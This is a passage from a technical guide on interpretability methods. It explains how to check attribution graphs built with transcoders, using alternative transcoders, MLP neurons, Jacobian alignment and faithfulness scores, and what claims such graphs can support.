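A path could also be an artifact of the transcoder used. The most direct check is to trace the same prompt with a denser transcoder, or with a plain one if the first had a skip connection.

A denser transcoder should replace some of the error nodes with features. The original path still holds if it carries a similar share of the influence and the new features mostly add detail to it. If the new features form a separate, stronger path, the first graph showed only what a few features could capture. Removing the skip connection may turn a direct edge into several steps, in which case the graph with the skip connection left out an intermediate computation.

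The comparison has to be between features' roles, because the individual features will differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values within each pair. With TopK, only 21,000 of about 262,000 features had a close match in the other run, and with JumpReLU, 67,000 did. A missing feature is therefore no cause for concern if another feature, or a small group, activates on the same text and affects the same later nodes.

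Researchers sometimes use an easier check, comparing the replacement model's predictions with the original model's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes, using low-L0 transcoders for the smallest and largest and standard ones for the other two, so a difference between graphs could come from the transcoders. The researchers used the check to test this. The low-L0 versions did as well as the standard ones or slightly better, and the one for the 0.6B model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. They concluded that poor transcoders did not explain why one circuit was missing at that size. The check makes a badly trained transcoder unlikely, but a replacement model can predict the right token through a different computation. Tracing one model with both kinds of transcoder would have been a stronger test.

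### Neurons as a second opinion

Another graph can use the model's own MLP neurons as features, which requires no transcoder training. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign, because neurons in the models they studied can be positive or negative. In each layer, they kept only the k most active features on each token, with k between 32 and 128.

As the section on skip connections explained, pruned neurons need a trained linear map, here called W, to imitate the model well. Leaving out a constant offset, the prediction is

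ŷ = W Σ aᵢdᵢ = Σ aᵢ(Wdᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and dᵢ its output direction. As the second form shows, the map only gives each neuron a new output direction. Unlike a skip connection, it does not let the layer's input bypass the active units.

With this correction, the neurons had lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions than transcoders did across several models, though their FVU was still higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the linear map partly on KL but evaluated the transcoders as released.

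They also compared replacement scores at matched L0 on 30 prompts. At 10 to 100 features per token, the range they consider practical, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Neurons are therefore a useful cross-check and a serious alternative to some transcoders.

#### Comparing local derivatives

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small input changes as the original MLP layer does. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output component with respect to each input component, describes this response. For a plain transcoder, it is the matrix W₂ᴬW₁ᴬ from the section on skip connections, which combines the decoder and encoder directions of the active features.

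Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP layer's own. A value of 1 would mean the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the same pattern. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. The features that closely match a single neuron gave the same value on their own, while the remaining features gave about 0.05. The limited number of active features doesn't fully explain the low values, because in late layers, an MLP layer pruned to the same number of neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

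This result casts doubt on the features that match no neuron, but they may still be useful. Derivatives describe only very small changes, and such a feature could capture what happens when a concept appears or disappears. The study didn't test this measure of faithfulness with interventions. It covered JumpReLU transcoders for single layers of dense Gemma 3 models, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

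If an important node in a graph closely matches a neuron, a practitioner can test it by ablating that neuron in the original model, and the result doesn't depend on the transcoder. In the last third of the layers, features that closely match a neuron make up at least 40% of the graph's nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. They are much less common in early layers, where another transcoder is the better check.

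### When the measures disagree

A transcoder can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 transcoders, which had skip connections, by putting the transcoders for all layers into the model at once, without error nodes, and training them on reconstruction error and KL together. They hoped this would preserve more of what matters to the model's computation and make error nodes less important. KL fell by more than a third, but the replacement score got slightly worse (see the section on measures).

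One possible reason for the lower score is that training on KL rewards a later transcoder for compensating for an earlier one's mistakes. In an attribution graph, the error nodes have already corrected those mistakes, so the compensation becomes a new error. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that giving reconstruction more weight might have worked better.

In experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and higher replacement scores, but there were signs that their responses to perturbations matched the original model's slightly less well.

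Reducing reconstruction error is therefore worthwhile only if it improves something else. As earlier sections showed, it usually does within a single design, but not reliably between designs. Before moving to a larger dictionary, a practitioner can compare two smaller ones on the same prompts. If the larger of the two explains no more of the output and predicts ablations no better, reducing FVU further is unlikely to be worth the compute.

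### What a graph can support

For the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B's graph contains a path through Texas features to Austin, along with shortcuts that run directly from Dallas to Austin. The claim that the model uses Texas on the way to Austin is about one path, so it needs different evidence from the claim that the model finds the capital by first identifying the state. The second claim is about the whole mechanism, and the shortcuts count against it.

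A graph supports a claim about one path if it meets these conditions:

- Error nodes supply only a small part of the input at each step, and no feature on the path needs them to be active.
- Changing an early feature has the expected effect at least two steps later, at a strength and layer range chosen beforehand, and a clearly larger effect than changing control features.
- The same intermediate concept appears with a second transcoder or with neurons.

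There are no agreed cutoffs for "small" or "clearly larger", so a report should include the numbers. A path that meets only the first two conditions may still be real, but any claim about it should name the transcoder.

To support a claim about a whole mechanism, the pruned graph also needs a high replacement score, and the circuit has to work largely by itself. Researchers test the second requirement by setting each component outside the circuit to its average activation. The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than averages alone. Published circuits can score well below 1. According to Shi and colleagues, the autoencoder circuits that one influential study actually interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

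An average over prompts can also mislead. In the verb-agreement project, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.53, but it worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others. A graph of 57 + 39 shows only how the model added those two numbers, so a claim about how it adds in general needs graphs and interventions for many prompts.

A graph supports neither kind of claim if error nodes supply most of the input to the important features, or if the expected effects appear only at extreme strengths. This can also be true of a graph with high scores. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model had made that choice through attention.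 A graph can also leave out the explanation when the answer depends on a feature staying inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which therefore don't appear in an ordinary graph of a confident answer. Comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown name can reveal them.
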